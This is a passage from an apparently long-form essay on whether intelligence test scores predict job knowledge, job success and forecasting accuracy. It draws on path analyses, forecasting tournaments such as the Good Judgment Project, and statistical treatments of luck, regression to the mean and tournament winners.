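The sorting that Steel and Fariborzi describe should appear in which jobs people get, even if it disappears from comparisons within a job. In 2007 the sociologist Tarmo Strenze pooled studies that had measured people's intelligence and then followed their careers. Intelligence correlated about 0.56 with education, 0.43 with occupational status and 0.20 with income. Parents' social position and school grades predicted these outcomes nearly as well.

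Test scores correlate less strongly with occupation than with qualifications, and less strongly still with income. Qualifications depend heavily on examinations, and occupations depend on qualifications, but income also depends on factors such as industry, region and whether someone works part-time. The more recent Nordic studies of earnings are consistent with a modest overall relationship, though their results differ for the highest earners.

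Income is also a poor guide to whether someone's beliefs are true, since a competent nurse may earn much less than a mediocre banker.

### How ability leads to knowledge and knowledge to success

Psychologists have tried to find out why people with higher scores do better at work, mainly by using path analysis. A researcher proposes a set of causes and effects, then uses the correlations between the variables to estimate the strength of each link. The strength of an indirect route is the product of the strengths of its links. For example, if a rise of one standard deviation in ability raises job knowledge by 0.5 standard deviations, and a rise of one standard deviation in knowledge raises performance by 0.4 standard deviations, then a rise of one standard deviation in ability raises performance by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 standard deviations through knowledge.

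Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, analyzed four studies with 1,474 people in total. Each study measured ability, experience, job knowledge, performance on sample tasks from the job, and supervisors' ratings. Ability and experience both had a substantial effect on job knowledge and a smaller direct effect on task performance. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on task performance. It also affected supervisors' ratings several times as strongly as task performance did, so supervisors seem to have rewarded what people knew more than how well they performed a standard set of tasks.

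In *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, Ree, Carretta and Teachout followed 3,428 officers through a 53-week pilot training course, measuring knowledge by classroom grades and flying performance by ratings of check flights. General ability influenced what the trainees learned in the classroom, which in turn influenced how well they flew.

A rough calculation with more recent figures also suggests that much of ability's effect on job performance comes through job knowledge. Cucina and Hayes put the average correlation between ability and job knowledge at 0.50. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a validity of 0.40 for job-knowledge tests, higher than its figure for ability tests. If ability helped only through knowledge, its correlation with performance would be 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.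 Estimates of the actual correlation that leave out most of the second correction run from 0.22 to 0.31. These figures come from different sets of jobs, so this is only a plausibility check.

Path analysis can't prove that the researcher has the causes in the right order or has included all of them. Ability and knowledge are often both measured with written tests, and people who read well or stay calm in examinations will do better on both, so the estimated link between ability and knowledge may be too strong. Opportunities to gain experience also matter. *The Role of Early Supervisory Experience in Supervisor Performance* analysed 570 soldiers and found that the 1986 model fitted best with an extra path from ability to experience. The more able soldiers apparently got more chances to supervise others, and would have learned things from this that equally capable soldiers without those chances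 didn't.

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, conclude that ability still predicts performance after extensive experience in a job.

The link between ability and knowledge is the part of this research most relevant to true beliefs. A job-knowledge test covers things like which valve to close first or what dose is safe, so a high score means that many of a person's beliefs about the job are correct. School exams do the same for subjects like chemistry and history. Taleb's complaint that such outcomes are only more tests is therefore weaker here than for careers, because an exam answer can be right or wrong about the world. Ability correlates 0.5 with job knowledge and 0.81 with exam results, which suggests that people with higher ability scores end up with considerably more true beliefs about subjects they have been taught.

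But learners are spared much of the work that the man with the painful knee has to do for himself, because someone else has chosen the questions, discarded the bad sources and told them which answers are correct. A pilot who learns the stall speed from a manual, for example, doesn't have to judge whether the manual is reliable. The evidence on school and job knowledge shows how well people absorb reliable information, but it gives little indication of how well they would recognize unreliable information.

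### What supervisors' ratings reward

The second link, from knowledge to success, is weaker evidence about whether people reach correct beliefs, because most studies measure success by supervisors' ratings. These may reflect punctuality, good humour or a willingness to stay late. Cucina and Hayes list other sources of error in ratings, including social and organizational pressures, badly designed rating scales and supervisors' limited chances to watch people work. A clerk who keeps pointing out a real flaw in the firm's forecasting method may be rated lower than a colleague who shares the boss's mistaken belief in it.

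Some studies have instead used hands-on tests, in which an observer scores workers as they perform actual tasks. Cucina and Hayes reanalyzed some of Hunter's other data and found that ability correlated 0.49 with hands-on tests and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, after correction for error in each measure but not for range restriction. Each of the two data sets had more than 3,000 people. In a large US Army project, ability correlated only 0.15 with a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers, but 0.63 with core technical proficiency, a score that combined knowledge tests, hands-on tests and ratings. Both Army figures are corrected for range restriction.

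One interpretation is that ratings are a bad measure and ability matters much more than the 0.22 or 0.31 suggests. Sackett's group objects that hands-on tests measure maximal rather than typical performance, the distinction that Stanovich uses against IQ tests. On his view, the gap between 0.49 and 0.27 is roughly what we should expect. Cucina and Hayes reply that soldiers in such studies often know the results are only for research and may not try especially hard. They add that personality predicted technical proficiency in the Army project at 0.26, slightly better than it predicted the ratings, which would be surprising if the hands-on tests captured only maximal effort.

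The existing data can't separate these explanations, because biased ratings and honest ratings of people who rarely use their ability would both lower the correlation. Hands-on tests come closer than ratings to measuring whether people get things right, but they mostly cover tasks with an established correct procedure. Researchers could instead judge people by results such as sales, profits or investment returns, which don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. But these results depend partly on luck, so someone with poor judgment can still do well in a good year.

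## Telling ability from luck in a record of results

Good sales in a year can come from good judgement or from luck, and so can a correct belief. The philosophers Ernest Sosa and John Greco base their accounts of knowledge on this difference. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa thinks people know something only when their belief is true because of their competence. Greco describes knowledge as success from ability rather than from luck. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief only by luck.

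Sosa uses "competence" to mean a disposition to succeed when one tries in suitable conditions. An archer keeps her skill while she is asleep, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Whether she hits the target on a given day also depends on her state, such as whether she is drunk or tired, and on her situation, such as whether there is enough light to aim. An observer can't tell from one success which of these was responsible, and so has to infer ability from a record of many attempts. The statistical tools for doing that come from mental testing.

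### True scores and regression to the mean

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, apply to forecasts the equation that psychometricians use for test scores:

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get over many sets of similar questions. "True" here does not refer to whether any particular belief is true. The error is whatever pushed a result above or below that average, such as a surprising election.

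People near the top of a list usually have both high true scores and errors in their favour. The errors won't repeat, so their next results tend to be closer to the average. People near the bottom tend to move up for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If two sets of results correlate at *r*, someone who was *d* standard deviations above the average in one can expect to be *r* × *d* standard deviations above it in the other. A firm that sends its ten worst forecasters on a course will therefore probably see them improve even if the course has no effect.

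Asking more questions makes the error smaller relative to the true score. Suppose a series of unrelated events each has a 70% chance of happening. Dora always says 0.7, and Emil, who knows nothing about the events, always says 0.5. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 1 with lower scores better, Emil gets 0.25 every time. Dora gets 0.09 when an event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so her long-run average is 0.21. If *k* of *n* events happen, Dora's total is 0.49*n* − 0.40*k* and Emil's is 0.25*n*, so Dora wins when more than 60% of the events happen.

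Over ten events, Dora has a 65% chance of winning and Emil has a 15% chance. There is a 20% chance that exactly six events happen, which results in a tie. Dora's chance of winning rises to 92% over 50 events and 98% over 100.

Against a rival who says 0.6, Dora would do better only 84% of the time over 100 events, and she would need about 400 events to reach 98%. Halving the gap between two forecasters' probabilities quadruples the number of events needed to tell them apart. Competent people who read the same news may well differ by less than Dora and this rival do.

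### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests.

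*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, analysed the first two years of IARPA's forecasting tournament, which had 199 questions. One asked whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012, and another whether the credit-rating agency Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. They chose which questions to answer and received the same small payment regardless of accuracy, though leaderboards showed the best scores. The analysis covered 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. On average, each attempted 121 questions.

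Their average score was 0.30 on the Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. Giving equal probabilities to all the answers would have scored 0.53. The group did better than chance, but that doesn't show whether some members were better than others. Sceptics, among whom Mellers and colleagues count Taleb, think political events are so unpredictable that the people who turn out to be right mostly had opinions that happened to fit. If so, success on one question should be almost no use for predicting success on the next.

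The researchers standardized the scores within each question, so that each forecaster's score measured how well they had done compared with everyone else who answered it. Then they calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the parts of a test agree. It is 0 if the parts are unrelated and close to 1 if the total is very consistent. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *c* between them, it is roughly *kc*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*). The result was 0.88, which would be normal for a good mental test.

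With 121 questions, an alpha of 0.88 requires an average correlation of only about 0.06 between any two questions. The sceptics are therefore nearly right about single predictions, since how well someone did on the Syrian question barely predicts how well they did on the Greek one. But results on a hundred such questions together make a fairly dependable record.

In another test, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted about 15 each. On the remaining questions, the average gap between the two groups was 0.54 on the standardized scale. That is large, because the overall averages of all 743 forecasters had a standard deviation of only 0.29. People who did well on one type of question also tended to do well on others, whatever the region or time span.

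All this rules out pure luck, but some of the consistency may not be ability. The project had randomly assigned some people to work in teams and some to take a short training course in probability. Teamwork correlated 0.30 with accuracy and training 0.17, and forecasters stayed in these conditions for months, which could have made their results more consistent. Questions also overlapped, so one lucky opinion could produce several successes. For example, someone unusually gloomy about the euro in 2011 would have been right or wrong on several questions at once.

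### Forecasters who stayed at the top

Each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters and put these "superforecasters" together in elite teams. The project's own account, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, "defying expectations of regression toward the mean" two years in a row. If they had reached the top by luck, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average.

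Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that forecasters' results in one year correlated 0.65 with their results in the next. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and there was some regression to the mean.

Ability alone can't explain both figures. With a correlation of 0.65 and scores that follow a bell curve, only about 27% of the people in the top 2% one year would be there again the next. Something else must have helped keep the superforecasters in the top 2%. The elite teams are a likely cause, since they gave people able colleagues to argue with and a reputation to defend. The project itself concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A better test of ability would have kept a random half of the top 2% in their old conditions.

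### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, began in 2017. It asked three research groups to find good ways to combine human judgement with computer models, and assigned volunteers to the groups at random so that no group could gain an advantage by recruiting better people. Himmelstein and colleagues belonged to one of the groups. In its first season, 1,939 people signed up and completed the tests, but only 559 made any forecasts. The analysis used the 326 who made at least five.

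They forecast 188 questions between March and November 2018. To see whether skill lasted, the researchers compared people's scores on the first 94 questions to close with their scores on the other 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on how they calculated the scores. So someone who scored 2 standard deviations above average in one half, better than about 98% of the others, should expect to score only 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations above average in the other half, better than about 76% to 79%.

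The figure of 0.36 is well below the alpha of 0.88 in the earlier tournament, but it comes from much shorter records. People in the later competition answered about 14 questions on average, or about seven in each half. If a record with reliability *r* becomes *m* times as long, its reliability rises to *mr*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*). Going from seven questions to 121 makes the record about 17 times as long, which would raise 0.36 to about 0.9. This calculation is rough, because a few people answered far more questions than the rest, but it suggests that the later forecasters may have been just as consistent as the earlier ones.

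### From one year to the next

The length of a record isn't the only thing that matters. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) defines forecasting talent as consistently strong performance compared with other forecasters, and collects the correlations that different researchers found between one part of a person's record and another. The table lists these correlations, along with how far above average a person who is 2 standard deviations above average on one part should expect to be on the other.

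| Forecasters | What the researchers compared | Correlation | Expected standing after a score of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 515 people | Two random halves of the questions | 0.75 | +1.5 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, first season | Earlier and later questions | 0.36 to 0.40 | +0.7 to +0.8 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, second season | Two sets of questions | 0.54 | +1.1 |
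| Good Judgment Project, Brier-score rankings | One year and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 | +0.7 and +0.9 |
| Good Judgment Project, market earnings | One year and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 | +0.5 and +0.4 |

The highest figure comes from dividing the questions at random, so that both halves covered the same months. Anything that affected a person's accuracy during those months, such as having plenty of free time, affected both scores. Many of these circumstances may have changed a year later. Kokotajlo suspects that volunteers' accuracy fell when they had a baby or started a new job and stopped reading the news. In Sosa's terms, the skill may have stayed the same while the person's state changed.

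The rankings in the fourth row were also less sensitive to ability because a forecaster who skipped a question received their group's average score on it, which pulled scores towards the middle. The comparison also left out people who had reached the top 2%, which is a case of range restriction. So the year-to-year correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 probably understate how lasting the differences between people were, while the 0.75 probably overstates it.

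Earnings were even less stable. Some of the project's volunteers traded in a prediction market, using play money to buy contracts that paid out if an event happened. Their earnings had a correlation of 0.18 from one year to the next, so a trader who earned more than average one year had a 56% chance of doing so again the next, compared with 65% for a forecaster whose rankings correlated 0.44. Traders could put a large part of their money on one event, so a single result could largely determine their earnings for the year, whereas one bad forecast can add at most 2 points to a Brier total. Even with play money and scores of events a year, earnings were mostly a poor guide to who would do well next time. This is a reason to be cautious about judging real investors by a few years' profits.

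### Easy questions and late answers

An average score means little if people answer different questions. Someone who mostly forecasts that small countries won't acquire nuclear weapons will have an excellent Brier score. Standardizing the scores within each question solves much of this problem, because a good score on an easy question is then only average. But it also gives an average result the same credit on every question. If a question about Armenian border law attracts only people who know a lot about the region, being average among them takes more skill than being average on a question about the American election.

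Item response models address this by estimating people's abilities and the properties of the questions together. In one of the most common versions, which test designers developed for questions with right and wrong answers, the chance that a person answers correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates people just above that difficulty from those just below it. If *b* is 0 and *a* is 2, a person with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of being right and a person with an ability of −1 has a 12% chance. If *a* is only 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the answer is much weaker evidence of who is better. If *b* is 3 and *a* is 2, both people will almost certainly be wrong, so the question barely distinguishes them.

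Himmelstein and colleagues adapted this approach to probabilities. Their model also allows for timing, because forecasts get easier as the closing date approaches. The model's ability estimates from the first half of the competition correlated 0.36 to 0.41 with people's results in the second half, depending on how they scored the second half. Simple standardized averages correlated 0.29 to 0.36. The gain is modest, but it required only computing time.

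Forecasters' choice of questions may itself be informative. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe research by Bennett and Steyvers that included questions with no correct answer. People who skipped more of these made more accurate forecasts on the real questions, with a correlation of 0.46. IQ tests rarely reward knowing when to have no opinion.

Timing can also make people look more skilled than they are. The usual Brier score for a question is an average over the days since a person's first forecast. Suppose Farid gives the right outcome 60% for 99 days and raises it to 95% on the last day, while Greta makes her only forecast, also 95%, on the last day. On a scale from 0 (best) to 2, he gets about 0.32 and she gets 0.005, though their forecasts were the same on the only day both had one. If Greta always waits, her scores will be consistently excellent, and her habit will look like skill on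 tests of consistency such as Cronbach's alpha.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, tested several scoring rules that take account of timing on four years of tournament data, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. They prefer one that gives errors more weight as a question nears its end, because a person who was right early and wrong late, when more information was available, was probably lucky at the start. Their scores led to different conclusions from the usual Brier score about who the better forecasters were. The scores also suggested that training and teamwork, which had appeared to improve accuracy, may not improve foresight in this sense. So part of what looks like stable ability depends on which scoring rule the tournament's organisers choose.

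### Why the winner is often not the best

Picking the top performer from a large field is less reliable than comparing two people. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) examines the difference by simulating contestants who forecast 100 events. Each event has a true probability, and each contestant's forecasts miss it by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random. A contestant who is off by 10 percentage points beats one who is off by 15 about 78% of the time, and beats one who is off by 20 about 92% of the time.

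He then entered 300 contestants whose errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

A perfect forecaster can lose a contest to less accurate ones by luck. For example, a contest might have 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening, scored by adding up the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so that lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random scores 26 on average but beats 25 about one time in seven. Perfect forecasters all give the same answers, so they all score 25. Among a hundred or more slightly inaccurate contestants, some will almost certainly guess in the right direction often enough to score below 25, and one of them will win.

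Aldous concludes that the Good Judgment Project's practice of picking out the top performers each year deserves some scrutiny. He acknowledges that the paradox in his model requires some contestants to come very close to the true probabilities. When he gave everyone errors of at least 15 points, the better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one might guess. He also notes that he assumed contestants make unrelated mistakes, although real forecasters read the same reports and tend to be wrong together.

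The paradox is therefore a good reason to doubt that a tournament's winner is its best forecaster. It is a weaker objection to choosing a group of top scorers and testing them on new questions, because luck on the old questions can't help them with the new ones. The superforecasters did well on new questions, but because they worked in elite teams, it is impossible to say how well they would have done alone.

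### When success is a sign of poor judgement

Aldous's lucky winners are a little worse than the best, but Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in 2010 that some kinds of success point to people who are worse than average. Their paper *Predicting the Next Big Thing* shows that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be evidence of bad forecasting.

Suppose a stock market crashes in 5 years out of 100. A warning sign appears before 4 of the 5 crashes, but also in 19 of the 95 ordinary years. A careful analyst who sees the sign gives a crash a probability of 4 in 23, or about 17%. A reckless analyst announces a crash whenever it appears. The reckless analyst therefore predicts 4 of the 5 crashes, and the careful one predicts none. Anyone who looks only at the years with crashes will hire the reckless analyst, whose announcements were wrong 19 times out of 23. Over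 all 100 years, the reckless analyst's Brier score is 0.20 and the careful one's is about 0.04, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

Denrell and Fang derived the result from a formal model and found it consistent with two laboratory experiments and with professional forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from Fang's business school, NYU Stern, warns that "forecasters of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

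The argument applies to people judged by their famous successes. Scoring every forecast, including the false alarms, removes most of the problem if the record is long enough. With only ten events, each with a 70% chance of happening, someone who always says 100% will still beat Dora, who always says 70%, about 15% of the time.

The most successful people can be less able than those just below them because they took big risks, but also because success breeds success. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model of the second cause by Denrell and Chengwei Liu. Music charts, for example, lead people to hear popular songs more often, which makes those songs more popular still. Early luck can grow into an enormous lead in markets like this, so the biggest hits tend to come from the markets where luck counts most. A moderate hit in a market without charts may therefore be better evidence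 of quality.

Real data don't always show this pattern at the very top. The editorial *Decision making and problem solving in organizations* summarizes work by Liu and Tsay, who compared the citation counts of academic publications with their merit as judged by surveyed academics. Citations and merit differed most for moderately successful publications. Early recognition could bring a mediocre publication some success, but the highest citation counts required both recognition and quality.

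In forecasting tournaments, early success mostly doesn't cause later success, because being right about one election doesn't affect the outcome of the next. Early success matters much more for reputations, since a commentator who makes one lucky call gets invited back and then has more chances to be right in public.

### The talent versus luck simulation

The best-known simulation of luck in careers is by Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018). *Talent vs Luck* suggests that chance helps explain why wealth is extremely unequal even though talent follows a bell curve. In the simulation, the most talented people almost never become the most successful, and mediocre but luckier people overtake them.

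Simulated people with different amounts of talent meet lucky and unlucky events at random over a working life. An unlucky event halves a person's money. A lucky event doubles it if the person manages to use the opportunity, and the probability of that equals their talent. Talent averages 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Because the gains and losses multiply, small differences in luck produce very large differences in money. A person with a talent of 0.6 who meets eight lucky and two unlucky events will typically end up with about 28 times as much as an equally talented person who meets five of each. A person with a talent of 0.8, better than about 98% of the population, who also meets five of each will typically end up with only twice as much as the person with a talent of 0.6 who had the same luck.

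The simulation shows that modest differences in ability are compatible with extremely unequal results, so a billionaire's wealth isn't evidence of equally extreme talent. It doesn't show how much luck matters in real careers, because Pluchino and colleagues, who call it a toy model, chose how often the events occur and how much each one changes a person's money. If a lucky event had raised a person's money by 10% instead of doubling it, the results would have been far less unequal.

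The finding about the most talented people is also less surprising than it sounds. Suppose talent and success both follow bell curves and correlate 0.5, an unusually high correlation for research on careers. The most talented of 1,000 people would be the most successful only about one time in twenty, because hundreds of others are nearly as able and some of them will be lucky. A mediocre person can therefore end up at the top of the simulated world even though it rewards talent on average, since more talented people use more of their opportunities.

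In the simulation, luck pushes the fortunes of two equally talented people further apart as their careers get longer. In a forecasting record, by contrast, the average Brier score tends to move closer to the true score as the forecaster answers more questions, so two equally good forecasters who answer enough of the same questions will end up with nearly the same score.

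## Whether people with higher scores make more accurate forecasts

A long record of forecasts shows fairly well who is more accurate, and because forecasts are checked against events, the result doesn't depend on a supervisor's or examiner's opinion. Several research teams have compared such records with the forecasters' scores on mental tests and found correlations from about 0.1 to 0.7.

### Volunteers in the tournaments

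The Good Judgment Project gave its volunteers several tests before they made any forecasts: a 12-item matrix test, three short number problems, the Cognitive Reflection Test (problems like the bat and the ball) and true-or-false quizzes on world affairs. The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. Mellers and colleagues compared the results with the accuracy of 743 people over the first two years, and also recorded how people went about forecasting. In the table, a positive correlation means that people who were higher on a measure tended to be more accurate.

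| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matrix test | 0.23 |
| Knowledge of world affairs (second-year quiz) | 0.20 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number problems | 0.09 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

The matrix test had the strongest correlation with accuracy of any of the tests, at 0.23, which means that the higher scorer of two forecasters is the more accurate one only 57% of the time. Combining the ability tests into one factor gave a correlation of 0.22. Ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a multiple correlation of 0.31 with accuracy and accounted for about 10% of the variation between forecasters. When the researchers added training, teamwork, time spent and updating, the multiple correlation rose to 0.64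 and the share of variation accounted for rose to about 41%.

How often people revised their forecasts was by far the best single predictor of accuracy, partly because later forecasts could use newer information. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, the effect of updating disappeared, while the effects of ability and knowledge remained. So frequent updaters made no better first guesses than others with the same ability and knowledge, but became more accurate by revising them.

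Nearly everyone who took the open-mindedness questionnaire approved of changing their minds, with an average of 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. But actually changing a forecast correlated five times as strongly with accuracy as the questionnaire score did. This suggests that the questionnaire measures only a small part of Baron's theory, which is about what people do with evidence, though it doesn't refute the theory.

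The Hybrid Forecasting Competition gave similar results. Himmelstein and colleagues tested 326 volunteers in its first season and found a correlation of 0.20 to 0.22 between an intelligence factor and forecasting accuracy, depending on how they calculated accuracy. The correlation for open-minded thinking was 0.15 to 0.20, a little higher than in the earlier results. People who were too sure of their answers in a quiz on politics made slightly worse forecasts.

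### Test scores against a track record

A person can take a test immediately, but a track record takes time to build. Himmelstein and colleagues examined how long that advantage lasts. They ordered the questions by when their answers became known, then predicted people's accuracy on the last 108 from their traits and whatever record each person had built up by then. Once 20 questions had closed, the record predicted accuracy better than the traits did.

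Until volunteers had answered about 40 questions, the number of forecasts they had made, a sign of enthusiasm, predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. After that, past accuracy became the best predictor.

In another check, the researchers predicted forecasters' accuracy on 64 questions from their traits, their accuracy on 60 earlier closed questions, or both. Traits alone gave a correlation of 0.22. Past accuracy alone gave 0.41 with the best method of scoring it, and using both gave 0.39. Test results therefore did not improve predictions for these forecasters when a fair record of their past accuracy was available.

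Tests were much more useful for improving a group's average forecast. On the later questions, a plain average of everyone's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.271, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. Giving more weight to people with promising traits improved the score to 0.239, and giving more weight to people with good forecasting records improved it to 0.238. Weighting requires only roughly separating better forecasters from worse ones, and a test battery that took under an hour did this as well as months of results.

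People's explanations of their forecasts also predict their accuracy. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to score the written reasons for 55,463 Good Judgment Project forecasts on sixty patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. A combined score correlated 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, compared with 0.23 for the matrix test. In a separate set of forecasts from another study, the combined score's correlation was 0.46. Part of the gap between the combined score and the matrix test may come from the project's training course, which taught people to look up past frequencies and also made them more accurate. A person's accuracy in the previous year was a better predictor than their explanations.

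### Twenty test scores and the same questions for everyone

In tournaments, people choose which questions to answer and how much to work on them. Merkle, who had earlier worked on the Good Judgment Project, removed both choices in a 2024 study with Petrov and colleagues, *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*. They recruited 170 people on Facebook and gave them all the same 15 forecasting questions and a battery of tests that produced 20 scores.

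Every question asked forecasters to predict a future value in a series of numbers. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gives an example from the same project: how much will American food prices have changed over the year to May 2024? Forecasters answer with several numbers in rising order. For example, a forecaster might answer 1%, 2% and 4%, meaning there is a 5% chance that the figure will be below 1%, a 50% chance that it will be below 2%, and a 95% chance that it will be below 4%.

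The score depends on how far each number is from the truth, with a heavier penalty when the truth falls on the side the person thought less likely. A person's 95% figure is the number they think the truth has a 95% chance of falling below. In a common version of the score, if that figure is 4 and the truth is 3, the penalty is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. If the truth is 5, the penalty is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. As with the Brier score, people can expect their best score by giving the numbers they really believe.

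The battery included matrices, number series and vocabulary, along with tests that IQ batteries leave out. In a test of "denominator neglect", people have to recognize that 1 chance in 10 is better than 9 in 100. In a test of Bayesian updating, they revise a probability as evidence comes in.

The average of the 20 scores correlated at 0.70 with forecasting accuracy, and a statistical model that weighted the tests gave 0.71. About eight months later the researchers repeated the study with 1,194 people and 36 questions and found a correlation of 0.67. In a pair of people, the one with the higher score was therefore the more accurate forecaster about three times in four.

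Much of this correlation came from very short tests. The denominator neglect test, which took two or three minutes, correlated above 0.5 with forecasting accuracy by itself. A set of six scores correlated at 0.61 and took about 17 minutes to collect, compared with 103 minutes for the whole battery.

The same research programme produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour test by a team that includes Himmelstein and Tetlock. The latest version explains 75% of the variation in people's forecasting accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. But the test includes real forecasting questions, so this figure partly reflects how well people's accuracy on some forecasts predicts their accuracy on others. Merkle's correlation of 0.67, which comes from mental tests alone, corresponds to 45% of the variation.

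The team also gave the test to superforecasters, and two thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile. If the tournament had picked the best 2% of the same population, and the test had a correlation of 0.87 with the same ability, almost all of them would have scored that high. The project had chosen the superforecasters years earlier, and they had earned their places by following the news for months, which an hour's test can't measure.

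The team found that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted forecasting accuracy even after they controlled for ordinary measures of general intelligence. Stanovich's theory implies this result, because he thinks a rational answer takes learned knowledge and reasoning strategies, which he calls mindware, as well as cognitive capacity.

Measurement error could explain some of the improvement from adding tests of specific skills. If forecasting accuracy depended only on general ability, with a correlation of 0.6, and a matrix test and a base-rate test each correlated 0.8 with general ability, then each test would correlate 0.48 with accuracy, and the two together would correlate 0.53. The base-rate test would improve the prediction only because two tests measure general ability more accurately than one. In Merkle's data, the matrix test correlated 0.58 with denominator neglect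 and 0.45 to 0.48 with Bayesian updating, so the tests overlap heavily. The specific skills may well matter in their own right, but researchers need to allow for measurement error before they can say how much.

A much smaller study, Ming's *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), also assigned people their questions. Students and other adults in Berkeley discussed ten randomly drawn questions in teams of three, then each gave their own probabilities. The questions came from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on events. Among the 35 people who worked without an AI model, general ability and matrix scores each correlated about 0.45 with accuracy. With so few people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.68.

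Another 42 people could consult an AI model, and among them the correlation between ability and forecast accuracy was only about 0.1. Ming thinks the model gives everyone a minimum level of performance, so their own ability matters less. This is plausible, but in groups this small the difference between 0.45 and 0.1 could also be chance.

### Why 0.2 and 0.7 can both be right

| Study | Forecasters | Questions | Tests | Correlation with accuracy |
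|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues | 743 volunteers with degrees | Own choice from 199 on world affairs | One matrix test | 0.23 |
| Himmelstein and colleagues, first season | 326 volunteers | Own choice from 188 on world affairs | Four ability tests | 0.20 to 0.22 |
| Himmelstein and colleagues, second season | 547 paid online workers | 398 on world affairs, at least five forecasts a session | One number-series test | 0.30 |
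| Ming | 35 students and other adults | Ten drawn at random | Matrix test | About 0.45 |
| Merkle and colleagues, first study | 170 people from Facebook | The same 15 number series | 20 test scores | 0.71 |
| Merkle and colleagues, second study | 1,194 people | The same 36 number series | 20 test scores | 0.67 |

Measurement error explains only a little of the difference. In the Good Judgment Project, the matrix test had a reliability of 0.71 and the accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88. Without measurement error, the correlation between them would have been 0.23/√(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29 instead of 0.23.

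Range restriction explains more. The project's volunteers all had degrees, and they averaged 8.6 out of 12 on the matrix test, compared with 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the Cognitive Reflection Test they did about as well as students at MIT. If their IQs had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, the formula that hiring researchers use to correct for this would raise the correlation from 0.29 to 0.41. The correction can't plausibly raise it to 0.7, because the volunteers' IQs would then need a standard deviation under 5 points, about the size of the chance error in a good IQ test.

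The length of the battery also matters. If *k* tests have an average correlation of *r* with accuracy and *c* with each other, their average score correlates with accuracy at

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

The 20 scores in Merkle's first study had an average correlation of 0.33 with each other. For their average to correlate 0.70 with accuracy, a typical single score must correlate about 0.42 with accuracy. So 0.42 is a fair comparison for the matrix test's 0.23, because the increase from 0.42 to 0.70 comes from combining many tests.

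The same formula gives a rough estimate of how well a conventional IQ test would have predicted accuracy. Four of the scores (matrices, number series, vocabulary and a test of abstract patterns) are typical IQ material, and they correlate 0.54 with each other on average. If each correlates 0.42 with accuracy, the average of the four scores correlates about 0.52 with it.

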